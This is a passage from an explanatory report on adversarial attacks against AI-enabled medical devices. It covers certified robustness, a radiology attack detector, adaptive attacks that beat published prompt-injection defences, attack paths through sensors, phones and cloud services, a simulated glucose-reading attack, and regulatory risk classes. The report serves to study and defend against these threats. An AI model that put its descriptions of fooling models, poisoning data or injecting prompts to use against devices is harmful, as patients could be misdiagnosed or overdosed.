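Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

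where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The leading answer keeps its majority while this value stays above one half. That holds for every r smaller than the certified radius:

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

If s = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and p = 0.99, the inverse normal of p is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size R alters each pixel by 0.58 / 224, or about 0.0026, which is about two-thirds of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack in the first section's worked example changed every pixel by two levels, for a total distance of about 1.76, so it falls well outside the guarantee.

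More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. With p still at 0.99, covering the two-level attack would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.76, or three-quarters of the brightness range, and few faint signs of disease would remain visible. The device has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, and using more copies increases the radius only a little. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the model must give the same answer on about 690 copies. Without more noise, R would be only about 0.95 even if the model gave the same answer on 100,000 copies.

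Accuracy also falls considerably. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, while an ordinary network of the same design gets about 76% right when nobody attacks it.

The guarantee means that a very faint alteration to this particular image of the patient can't change the device's answer. The answer can still be wrong, because a smoothed model can be wrong about an image and remain wrong throughout the certified radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover a conspicuous patch, a redrawn X-ray, a swapped scan or a false glucose reading, all of which can lie far outside the radius.

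A larger radius isn't always better for the patient, either. A small early lesion might make a square of 5 by 5 pixels brighter by a tenth of the full range. The images with and without the lesion would then be 0.5 apart, which is inside the radius of 0.58. If the model has certified the healthy image as healthy, it must also call the image with the lesion healthy, because the guarantee covers every change within the radius, whether it comes from an attacker or from disease.

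### Detecting altered images

A developer can try to detect and reject altered inputs instead of making the model robust to them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and compares the model's output before and after. The output for a genuine image should change only slightly. On an altered image, the noise should disrupt the attacker's pattern and push the output back towards the original answer. The detector raises an alarm when the output shifts by more than a threshold based on how much it normally shifts for genuine images.

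Tests of the detector covered chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four standard attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of altered images and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of genuine ones. Detection rates for individual combinations ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%.

These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When the researchers included these failed attacks for one chest X-ray model, detection fell to 86.1%. That measure is arguably too harsh, since a failed attack does no direct harm.

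The false alarms may be a bigger practical problem. If an attacker had altered one scan in 10,000, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms and probably one true alarm for every 10,000 scans. Staff who investigated 300 alarms without finding an attack might well stop taking them seriously.

### Attacks designed against the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account. If the defence is a detector, the attacker looks for an alteration that fools the model without triggering the detector. High detection rates on standard attacks are weak evidence that a detector will catch adaptive ones, because standard attacks aren't designed to avoid detection.

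Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, but they didn't try one. They argue that noise destroys information, so an alteration that survives it would be difficult to make. That is a reason to expect an adaptive attack to be hard, but it falls well short of showing that one is impossible.

Their set-up gives reason for doubt. The attacks that altered images in repeated steps stopped as soon as the model's diagnosis changed, so the altered images were probably only just past the boundary between the two diagnoses, where noise can easily push them back. Alterations that moved images further past the boundary might survive the noise, but the experiment didn't test this. Han and colleagues' altered ECG still fooled their network after they added noise, so alterations that survive noise exist, at least for ECGs.

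The researchers concede that the detector would be weaker against patches, and they rely on people to notice them. Relying on people is reasonable when a radiologist reads every scan, but not when a device acts on the image without human review.

Earlier defences give good reason to insist on adaptive tests. The 2020 copy of RobustBench includes defences, published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, whose robust accuracy fell below 0.3% under attack. Many failed defences had only made the gradient harder to follow, which stops a simple gradient attack without making the model much more robust. RobustBench's organisers therefore accept only defences without randomness, although they acknowledge that some randomised defences, such as randomised smoothing, have a proven guarantee. The radiology detector uses randomness and has no such guarantee.

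Developers' own adaptive tests aren't always enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted such tests. A convincing test of the radiology detector would give independent attackers full knowledge of it and let them try to cause a wrong diagnosis without triggering it.

### Defences against prompt injection

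Language models have the same problem with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Some reworded the developer's instructions, some retrained the model, and others added a filter. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

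These weren't medical systems, and a hospital could limit how many attempts an attacker gets. But the result makes it hard to trust a low attack success rate measured only with a fixed list of malicious prompts. Certified robustness doesn't transfer easily to text, because deleting one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation inside its prompt, so the NCSC advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. It also says a language model may be the wrong choice where the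 remaining risk is unacceptable.

NIST takes a similar view of machine learning in general. When it announced the 2024 edition of its taxonomy of attacks, it said no foolproof protection existed yet and told users to be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, still describes the available defences as incomplete.

### What a manufacturer can claim

With current methods, a manufacturer can honestly claim partial protection within stated limits. For example, it could report that a classifier keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker with full access changes each pixel by up to 4/255, and that the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points. It should name the attacks it used and say whether independent testers designed any of them against the defence. If it uses randomised smoothing, it can also give the certified radius and the share of patients'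 images certified at that radius.

None of these figures would support a claim that the model is safe from attack. A robust accuracy of 60% means that an attacker who stays within the limit can still get a wrong answer on four images in ten, and an attacker who can make larger changes may succeed on more.

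## Could an attacker reach the model inside a working device?

An attacker could probably reach the model in many connected devices, often without breaking into the device that holds it. The sensors, phones and servers that supply the model's data have known security flaws, and hospitals are slow to fix them. However, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone fooling a clinical model in use, and an attacker with that access could often do harm more simply.

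### From the patient to the model

In the glucose management system from the first section, each reading travels over Bluetooth to the patient's phone and then to a cloud server, where the model runs. The model's output returns to the phone and sometimes goes straight to an insulin pump. A hospital scan goes from the scanner to an attached computer, then to the image archive (the server that stores the hospital's scans), and then to the model.

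Someone could interfere at any of these points, or earlier, while the manufacturer is training or updating the model.

| Place | What an attacker would need | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, camera or scanner | To be near it, or a flaw in its software | One patient, or everyone who uses shared equipment |
| Wireless link | To be within radio range | Patients nearby |
| Phone | A flaw in the phone or its apps | The phone's owner |
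| Image archive | Access to the hospital's network | The hospital's patients |
| Cloud service | A flaw in the service, or a stolen login | Every patient whose data it handles |
| Training data | Control of enough of the data | Everyone whose device gets the finished model |
| Software update | Control of the manufacturer's update system | Everyone who installs the update |

Known flaws are common along these paths. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* cites a survey that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products from 117 vendors. Attack code was publicly available for 160 of them. Most of the 993 were in hospital software rather than in the devices themselves.

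Poisoning the training data is harder than changing a reading while the device is in use, because the attacker has to alter much more data. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* describes poisoning as a concern mainly in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where the same equipment records many patients. Many manufacturers retrain their models on recent data, so an attacker who controlled that equipment for long enough could influence the next version of the model.

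An attacker could get in through an update, but missing updates are probably the more common problem. In *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, Hodson (2026) reports that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update to their equipment, and that 53% of the equipment has critical vulnerabilities. These figures come from the company's announcement of a project to solve this problem, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious. The 53% also matches a figure in a US Federal Bureau of Investigation notice about connected hospital devices, so it may not be independent evidence.

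Medical device manufacturers have trouble predicting which flaws will matter because patients and clinics often connect parts from several makers after the sale. One diabetes app works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with any approved ordinary meter. *SAMD* contrasts medical devices with cars and factory equipment, where one company typically designs both the device and its cloud software. Two small flaws can also add up to a large one. Someone who can alter glucose readings would find it easier to choose believable false ones if the patient's phone also revealed when they eat and inject insulin, which on its own may look like a minor privacy problem.

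### How many devices are exposed?

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the University of Virginia and other institutions studied this question for 15 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their 2025 paper reports that 11 were open to false data injection, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death.

Researchers assessed 15 devices using public documents, without attacking the devices themselves. For each device, they identified or guessed the type of model, looked for published attacks on that type, and searched for known flaws in the equipment and connections the device uses. According to the 2024 review behind this work, a published attack on one type of model doesn't prove that a particular device using that type is vulnerable.

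The figure of 11 out of 15 is also less reliable than it looks. The 2025 paper credits it to the 2024 review, but that review lists 20 devices, and only 12 of them are among the 15. The review records a known attack or flaw in compatible sensing equipment for nine of its 20 devices. The 2025 paper also counts weaknesses in phones and cloud services, so more devices qualify. For example, the 2024 review found no known flaw in the sensors that supply data to one insulin-dosing app, whereas the 2025 paper lists flaws in the phone's operating system.

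The two papers give different models for some of the same devices. For a brain-injury test, the 2024 review lists a combination of two deep neural networks, while the 2025 paper lists logistic regression, a linear model like the one in the first section's worked example. For a diabetes app, one paper lists a neural network designed for images and the other lists a set of decision trees. Manufacturers rarely publish these details, so outsiders have to guess.

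These errors matter most for evasion attacks, which exploit how a particular model responds to small changes, and less for false data injection, which can work on almost any model. The 15-device count is therefore reasonable evidence that many devices depend on insecure equipment, but weak evidence about how easily their models can be fooled.

### A simulated attack on glucose readings

The 2024 review also tested one route in simulation. The attacker could change the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, and could see but not alter the patient's meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results. As in the first section's example, the attacker tried to make the model predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low. The intended target was a commercial app, but its model is confidential, so the test used a published model and eight weeks of stored data from six people with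 type 1 diabetes.

The attack's success rate varied widely between patients. When glucose was actually low, the attack succeeded on 72.4% to 100% of fasting readings and 28% to 100% of readings after a meal. When glucose was normal, it succeeded on 67.4% to 100% of fasting readings and 44.2% to 97.9% of readings after a meal. The researchers suspect that some patients' richer histories made their models harder to mislead.

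But this was a weak test of adversarial vulnerability. Every false reading had to be in the high range, above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient or 180 mg/dL after a meal, and a model that receives high readings is usually correct to predict high glucose. More surprisingly, the attack sometimes failed, presumably because the model's other inputs lowered its prediction.

The researchers also did not simulate the break-in. They relied on earlier work showing that attackers can exploit Bluetooth flaws, then altered the stored readings directly. The simulation supports the conclusion that believable false readings can lead to a dangerous prediction, but not that anyone could do this to a particular commercial app.

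### What manufacturers disclose about security

Public documents do little to help hospitals judge these risks. The researchers examined the summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA, which publishes them. For over 65% of devices with learned components, the summary either gave no method for assessing security or gave one the researchers considered inadequate. Until 2014, no summary mentioned a security assessment.

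The 2024 review had put the share at over 80%. Some of the improvement is probably real, since recent summaries mention security more often. But the FDA's list of such devices nearly doubled between the two counts, and newer devices make up much of the second count.

A public summary contains only part of what a manufacturer sends to the FDA, so it may leave out a thorough assessment. But even a careful assessment can be limited to the manufacturer's own product. The developers of one eye-screening system considered several security risks in their own software but did not assess the camera that supplies its images. That camera came with a computer running Windows 7, and the vendor had decided not to fix one known flaw because it expected most users to move to Windows 10.

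A newer, broader report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, covers security threats specific to machine learning devices during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance (AAMI, 2026). The FDA now recognises the report.

### What attackers have done so far

The best-known attacks on medical technology companies in 2026 involved ordinary computers and records. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* describes two. In March, an Iranian-sponsored group called Handala got into an administrator account at Stryker and wiped tens of thousands of the company's devices. In April, the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken more than nine million records containing personal information from Medtronic. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) counts at least ten medical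 technology companies attacked during the year, with effects including IT failures, leaked health data and disrupted treatment.

TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* describes a survey of 551 people in healthcare organisations, all of them involved in buying devices. Of these, 24% reported attacks that affected medical devices over the past year. Among that group, 80% reported a moderate or significant effect on patients, which could mean anything from delayed scans to interrupted critical care. RunSafe, the company behind the survey, sells device security software and benefits from a high figure. The 24% could also include attacks that didn't involve a model, such as ransomware that shut down a scanner.

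The FDA has recorded more direct dangers. It gave its most serious classification to a recall of remote controllers for insulin pumps over a security flaw, which affected over 90,000 users. A separate recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and control insulin delivery. Both recalls concerned potential vulnerabilities, not known attacks on patients.

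The 2024 review says nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system like the one it simulated. The 2023 ophthalmology review mentioned in the first section found no real-life adversarial attack anywhere in medicine. The 2026 incidents don't clearly change that record.

### Why would anyone fool the model?

Sceptics have a good argument that attackers with enough access can do harm without fooling a model, so a more robust model would not stop them. Someone who can send commands to an insulin pump has no need to trick a model into recommending too much insulin. Someone who controls a hospital's image archive can delete the scans or demand a ransom for them. Handala used administrator access at a large device manufacturer to wipe machines, which took no knowledge of machine learning.

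The argument is weaker when the attacker controls only the model's input and needs that input to look normal. A doctor may notice a scan that belongs to someone else, and an app can reject an impossible glucose reading, but a faint alteration could get past both. Clinics that take their own photographs and patients who upload photographs also control the input without breaking into anything. Anyone who can send a hospital a letter can give text to a language model that reads the hospital's mail.

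Fraud is the most developed example. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* repeats two scenarios from Finlayson and colleagues. In one, an insurer that has to pay for eye surgery whenever a patient meets an official guideline adds noise to borderline photographs so that fewer patients qualify. In the other, an eye doctor puts a pattern on the camera lens that makes an outside system classify every patient as diseased. Both are hypothetical, and there are simpler ways to commit medical fraud. But if insurers start to require a supporting result from a model before they pay, people who want the money will have a reason to fool the model.

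Extortion is already common, as the Medtronic case shows, but it fits this kind of attack less well because extortionists have to tell the victim what they have done, and the error is then no longer hidden. The threat alone might still work. If someone credibly claimed to have poisoned a diagnostic model, the hospital would struggle to check the claim and might have to stop using the model.

An attacker might also want to harm one particular person without anyone knowing. In 2013, former US Vice President Dick Cheney revealed that his pacemaker's wireless function had been switched off for fear that someone might send it a malicious signal.

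Such an attack could easily go unnoticed. The 2025 paper found over 1,460 adverse event reports for devices with learned components between 2015 and 2024, about 7.8% of which involved injuries. Around 60.7% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings. In one report, a heart monitor's algorithm marked an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. Nothing suggests that an attacker caused this, but an evasion attack on an ECG classifier could produce the same report.

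The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice straight away. Biasin and colleagues similarly point out that an attack nobody has discovered may still have happened. This is a reason to be unsure how often attacks occur, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they are common.

Copies of a device often run the same model, so an alteration that fools one copy may well fool the rest. But an attacker who delivers it through phones or Bluetooth links has to reach patients one at a time. To harm thousands of patients at once, an attacker would probably need to reach the cloud service, the training data or the update system. Manufacturers have far fewer of these to protect than phones and Bluetooth links, but the Stryker attack shows how much damage a single compromised administrator account can do.

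### Does better AI make an attack more likely?

AI systems can now do part of the planning for an attack. SAMD uses language models to help manufacturers find weaknesses before a device goes on sale. It looks up known flaws in the equipment around a device and describes how an attacker might use them to feed the model false data. In tests on five FDA-cleared devices, its attack scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, and the slowest took just over three minutes to produce.

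These results need some caution because a language model graded the scenarios, and a plausible description of an attack does not show that the attack would work. The tool was also less reliable at the earlier step of finding relevant flaws, where more than a third of those it returned were irrelevant (a precision of 63.2%). However, the tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer models are considerably better at security work.

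Faster attacks are especially worrying when repairs are slow. If an attacker with AI help could turn a published flaw into a working attack within a week, a hospital that took the average 491 days to install the update would be exposed for about 16 months. Unauthorised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are another concern for hospitals, although *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) presents them mainly as a threat to personal information.

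Better AI mainly reduces the skill an attack requires. Working out how a flaw in a glucose meter could mislead a model and injure a patient takes knowledge of security, machine learning and medicine. Few people have all three, but a language model can supply some of each. Better AI doesn't give anyone a new reason to fool a medical model, and the same tools would help an attacker who preferred ransomware. Even so, a manufacturer that decided a few years ago that an attack was too difficult to worry about should reconsider.

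## What do device risk classes measure?

Device risk classes measure how much harm a device could do in its intended use and how much regulatory control that harm justifies. None of the main schemes bases a device's class on how well its model resists attack. Two retinal screening products with the same intended use normally fall into the same class, even if one model keeps most of its accuracy under attack and the other loses all of it.

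### The declared purpose comes first

Classification starts from the intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients that the manufacturer declares. UK regulators call this the intended purpose, a core principle of device regulation according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. (The MHRA is the UK's medicines and devices regulator.)

The same model can be a medical device in one product and not in another, even if it is just as easy to fool in both. For example, software that transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). If the software also suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions as a device.

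US law also excludes some software that hospitals rely on, including electronic patient records and programs that only store, transfer or display certain data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes another exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A doctor who does this may catch a wrong recommendation, but probably not if an attacker has also altered the records the doctor checks.

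The FDA usually doesn't oversee general wellness products either. A watch that estimates how well its owner slept is normally a wellness product, but one that uses similar readings to detect sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) is a medical device.

### Three classes in the United States

The FDA assigns each type of device to one of three classes according to the controls needed to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

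- Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, correct labelling and injury reports. Most can go on sale without FDA review.
- Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Most go through a review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the predicate).
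- Class III devices support life, are important in preventing serious damage to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the other controls aren't enough for them. They usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself.

A new type of device with no predicate starts in class III by default. Its manufacturer can use the De Novo route to ask for class I or II, and if the FDA agrees, later products can use the device as their predicate. The US class is therefore an imperfect measure of severity. A device can be in class III simply for being new, and one with a dangerous function can be in class II if the FDA thinks special controls can manage the risk.

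In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin tool, through the 510(k) process, which relies on comparison with an older product. According to IntuitionLabs, a language model talks to patients and records their glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the tool then carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined. The clearance is based on UpDoc's equivalence to an insulin dose calculator that doesn't hold conversations.

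An attacker might be able to inject prompts through the conversation, a route the older calculator didn't have. The FDA may have examined this during its review, but it accepted the calculator as the predicate. The physician's instructions limit what a fooled model could do, though a wrongly recorded glucose reading might still lead to the wrong dose.

### EU Rules 11 and 22

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves. For the higher classes, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

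Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

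The class under Rule 11 therefore depends mainly on the worst harm that could follow from a decision. The cause of a wrong output does not affect the class, because a missed stroke is equally serious whether it results from a software bug, a poor scan or an attacker. The class therefore reflects the harm an attack could do, but not how easily someone could carry it out.

Rule 22 accounts for automation by putting a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment without a person approving each step, and automated external defibrillators. If several rules apply to a device, the strictest one decides its class.

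In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would change Rule 11 and let more software stay in the lower classes. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The EU classes given here follow the 2017 wording.

### The international grid

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a scheme for software that is a medical device in its own right. It assigns a category from I (lowest) to IV (highest) based on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is. EU guidance on Rule 11 links each combination of these two factors to an MDR class, shown here in brackets.

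| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

A situation is critical if the patient needs accurate or timely treatment to avoid death or long-term disability. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It counts as driving clinical management if it guides the next step, as triage software does, and as informing clinical management if it only adds to what the clinician knows.

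The grid is more lenient than a literal reading of Rule 11. Software that only informs a decision about a critically ill patient is in class IIa on the grid, although the decision could be fatal. The reasoning is that clinicians will weigh the output against other evidence. That is sensible for ordinary errors, but an attacker may be able to alter the other evidence too.

### When is a device "high-risk" under the AI Act?

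The EU AI Act uses MDR classification to decide which medical devices count as high-risk. A device is high-risk if the AI system is the device itself or one of its safety components, and the MDR requires a notified body to assess the device. In practice, this covers AI devices in class IIa and above. A class I device that its manufacturer self-certifies is normally not high-risk by this route.

The AI Act makes no further distinction between the MDR classes. Software that helps a doctor assess a mild skin condition can have the same high-risk status as a closed-loop insulin system. High-risk status under the Act doesn't in turn raise a device's MDR class.

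The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed manufacturers' duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices. Manufacturers' duties for these products would otherwise have started in August 2027.

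The Commission's proposed MDR revision would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could introduce similar requirements through medical device law instead.

### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which composes new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Its announcement described a possible two-axis framework for assessing risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the horizontal axis represents what a function does and how independently, and the vertical axis how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

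There are four positions on the activity axis, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out with some of the FDA's examples:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
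- Fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. They generally carry more risk than information, but the risk also depends on the consequences. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, because that drug can cause dangerous bleeding.

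Advice alone can also be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. The agency places advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, high on it, even though a person still has to act on the advice.

Several other factors could affect how a function is classified. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, and that the FDA raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. A conversation can also drift from general information into instructions. According to Innolitics, the FDA doesn't think that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an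 instruction less directive.

The FDA is also considering a higher position for functions that measure something or process a signal, because users often can't check the result. The FDA is concerned with errors in general, but this also matters for attacks, because a patient can't tell by looking at a glucose reading whether someone has changed it.

### What the framework would change

The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper describing the framework is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

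Lawyers disagree about how much would have to change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the suggestions for review before sale fit existing processes, while some ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts dramatic changes to the review system that would almost certainly need new legislation.

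Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. Wilson Sonsini says the FDA deliberately didn't use the grid to set a device's class, though it probably gives some idea of how the agency is thinking about classification. For now, the FDA expects to keep judging these devices by their intended use and technological characteristics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The same article reports that the FDA official leading the work wants to produce formal guidance. That could take a while, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices came years before the main guidance documents, as Covington notes.

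The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has an interest in the answer because it sells regulatory services to manufacturers, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a model. That argument is reasonable for drift but weaker for attacks, because monitoring average performance could easily miss an attack on one patient.

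### What commenters asked for

Comments on the paper were due by 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports using the two axes to decide what evidence a manufacturer should provide, but opposes letting them become a new classification system by default. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between non-directive and action-directing information isn't obvious and two manufacturers could place similar products differently.

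The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries. If a small difference in how a product is described leads to a much heavier burden, companies may design products to stay below the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but existing schemes do have this problem. Under the MDR, moving from class I to class IIa requires a notified body and, for an AI device, brings high-risk status under the AI Act.

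The Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA is considering for patient-facing tools. It argues that a tool shouldn't count as riskier just because a patient uses it, and that regulators should look at what happens between the output and the clinical action. For example, a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is a good argument for judging each function separately, but it doesn't resolve the FDA's concern that patients may act on a wrong answer before anyone else sees it.

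Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The makers probably are best placed to evaluate adversarial vulnerability, since a hospital rarely has the model's weights.

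### Four functions under each scheme

The table applies the schemes to four functions. The US classes are those of existing device types. The EU entries come from applying Rules 11 and 22 and the EU guidance, but a notified body could classify a particular product differently. The last column is only illustrative, because the FDA wrote its framework for generative AI and most products with these functions use other models.

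| Function | US class | EU MDR class | High-risk under AI Act? | IMDRF category | Likely place on FDA's 2026 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening without a doctor reading the image | II | IIb, or IIa if the harm counts as less serious | Yes | III | Action-directing or action-taking; fairly severe |
| Stroke triage that alerts a specialist | II | IIb, or III on a strict reading | Yes | III | Action-directing; severe |
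| Automated insulin dosing in a closed loop | II or III | III | Yes | III or IV, if the software is a separate device | Fully autonomous; severe |
| Wellness estimate, such as a sleep score | Usually not a device | Usually not a device | No | Outside the grid | Non-directive; limited, if it is a device at all |

The schemes agree on the wellness estimate and differ most on closed-loop insulin systems. Under the EU's Rule 22, such a system is in class III because it measures glucose and adjusts treatment itself. In the US, its class depends on how the manufacturer puts the system together.

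In 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, a complete system that adjusted background insulin automatically, as a class III device. In 2019, it used the De Novo route to classify Tandem's Control-IQ, dosing software designed to work with compatible pumps and glucose sensors, as class II. The FDA wrote special controls for this new type of device, including requirements for secure communication between the parts.

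Too much insulin can kill a patient under either the US or the EU system. The FDA decided that special controls were enough to manage the risk from this type of insulin controller. The EU rule puts every closed-loop treatment device in the top class, whatever controls the manufacturer has added. The US approach gives manufacturers a reason to meet published requirements, but a hospital can learn little from the label "class II" about how bad a failure could be.

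Retinal screening, stroke triage and Control-IQ are all in US class II, although the time available to correct an error is very different. A patient whose retinopathy goes undetected may have months before losing any sight, and another screening visit might catch it. Someone with a blocked artery in the brain has hours at most, and a large overdose of insulin can also become dangerous within hours. Urgency is part of the IMDRF scheme's definition of a critical situation, but retinal screening and stroke triage are still both in category III, because screening counts as diagnosis in a serious situation and triage only drives management in a critical one.

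Small changes in intended use can also move a product into a different class. EU guidance lists software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment decisions as a class III example. Software that analyses the same scans but only alerts a specialist could be in class IIb. The alert leaves more room for human review, so the lower class makes sense if hospital staff promptly read every scan anyway. But if they start to read only the flagged scans, a fooled model could delay treatment just as a wrong diagnosis would.

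### Where resistance to attack would fit

Lenz compares the FDA's two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, greater autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. That covers only part of the probability, which for any one use of a device can be written as

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(harm, given a wrong output)

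Autonomy affects the second factor, but neither axis measures resistance to attack, which affects the first. The MDR rules and the IMDRF grid have the same gap. They classify devices by what a wrong output could do and how much people would rely on it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving resistance to attack out of a device's risk class, but it depends on attacks staying rare. Suppose a stroke model ordinarily misses 10% of strokes, but misses 90% when an attacker has altered the scan. If attackers altered one in every 10,000 stroke scans, the model would miss about 10,008 strokes in 100,000 instead of 10,000. At that rate, ordinary accuracy would matter far more to patients than resistance to attack. However, attackers choose how many scans to alter. Someone who gained control of the cloud service that delivers the scans could alter all of them, and the model would miss 90,000 strokes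 in 100,000 for as long as the attack lasted.

Robustness would also be an awkward basis for a legal category. A single software update could change a device's robustness, and models can rank differently on different tests, as they did for chest X-rays. A manufacturer could therefore pick the test that put its product in the lower class.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten areas for testing a device before sale. Innolitics lists prompt injection among the things a manufacturer might test under one of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". A device's position on the grid would help decide how much of this testing it needs, but the test results wouldn't change that position.

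## How do current rules treat a known weakness that has no fix?

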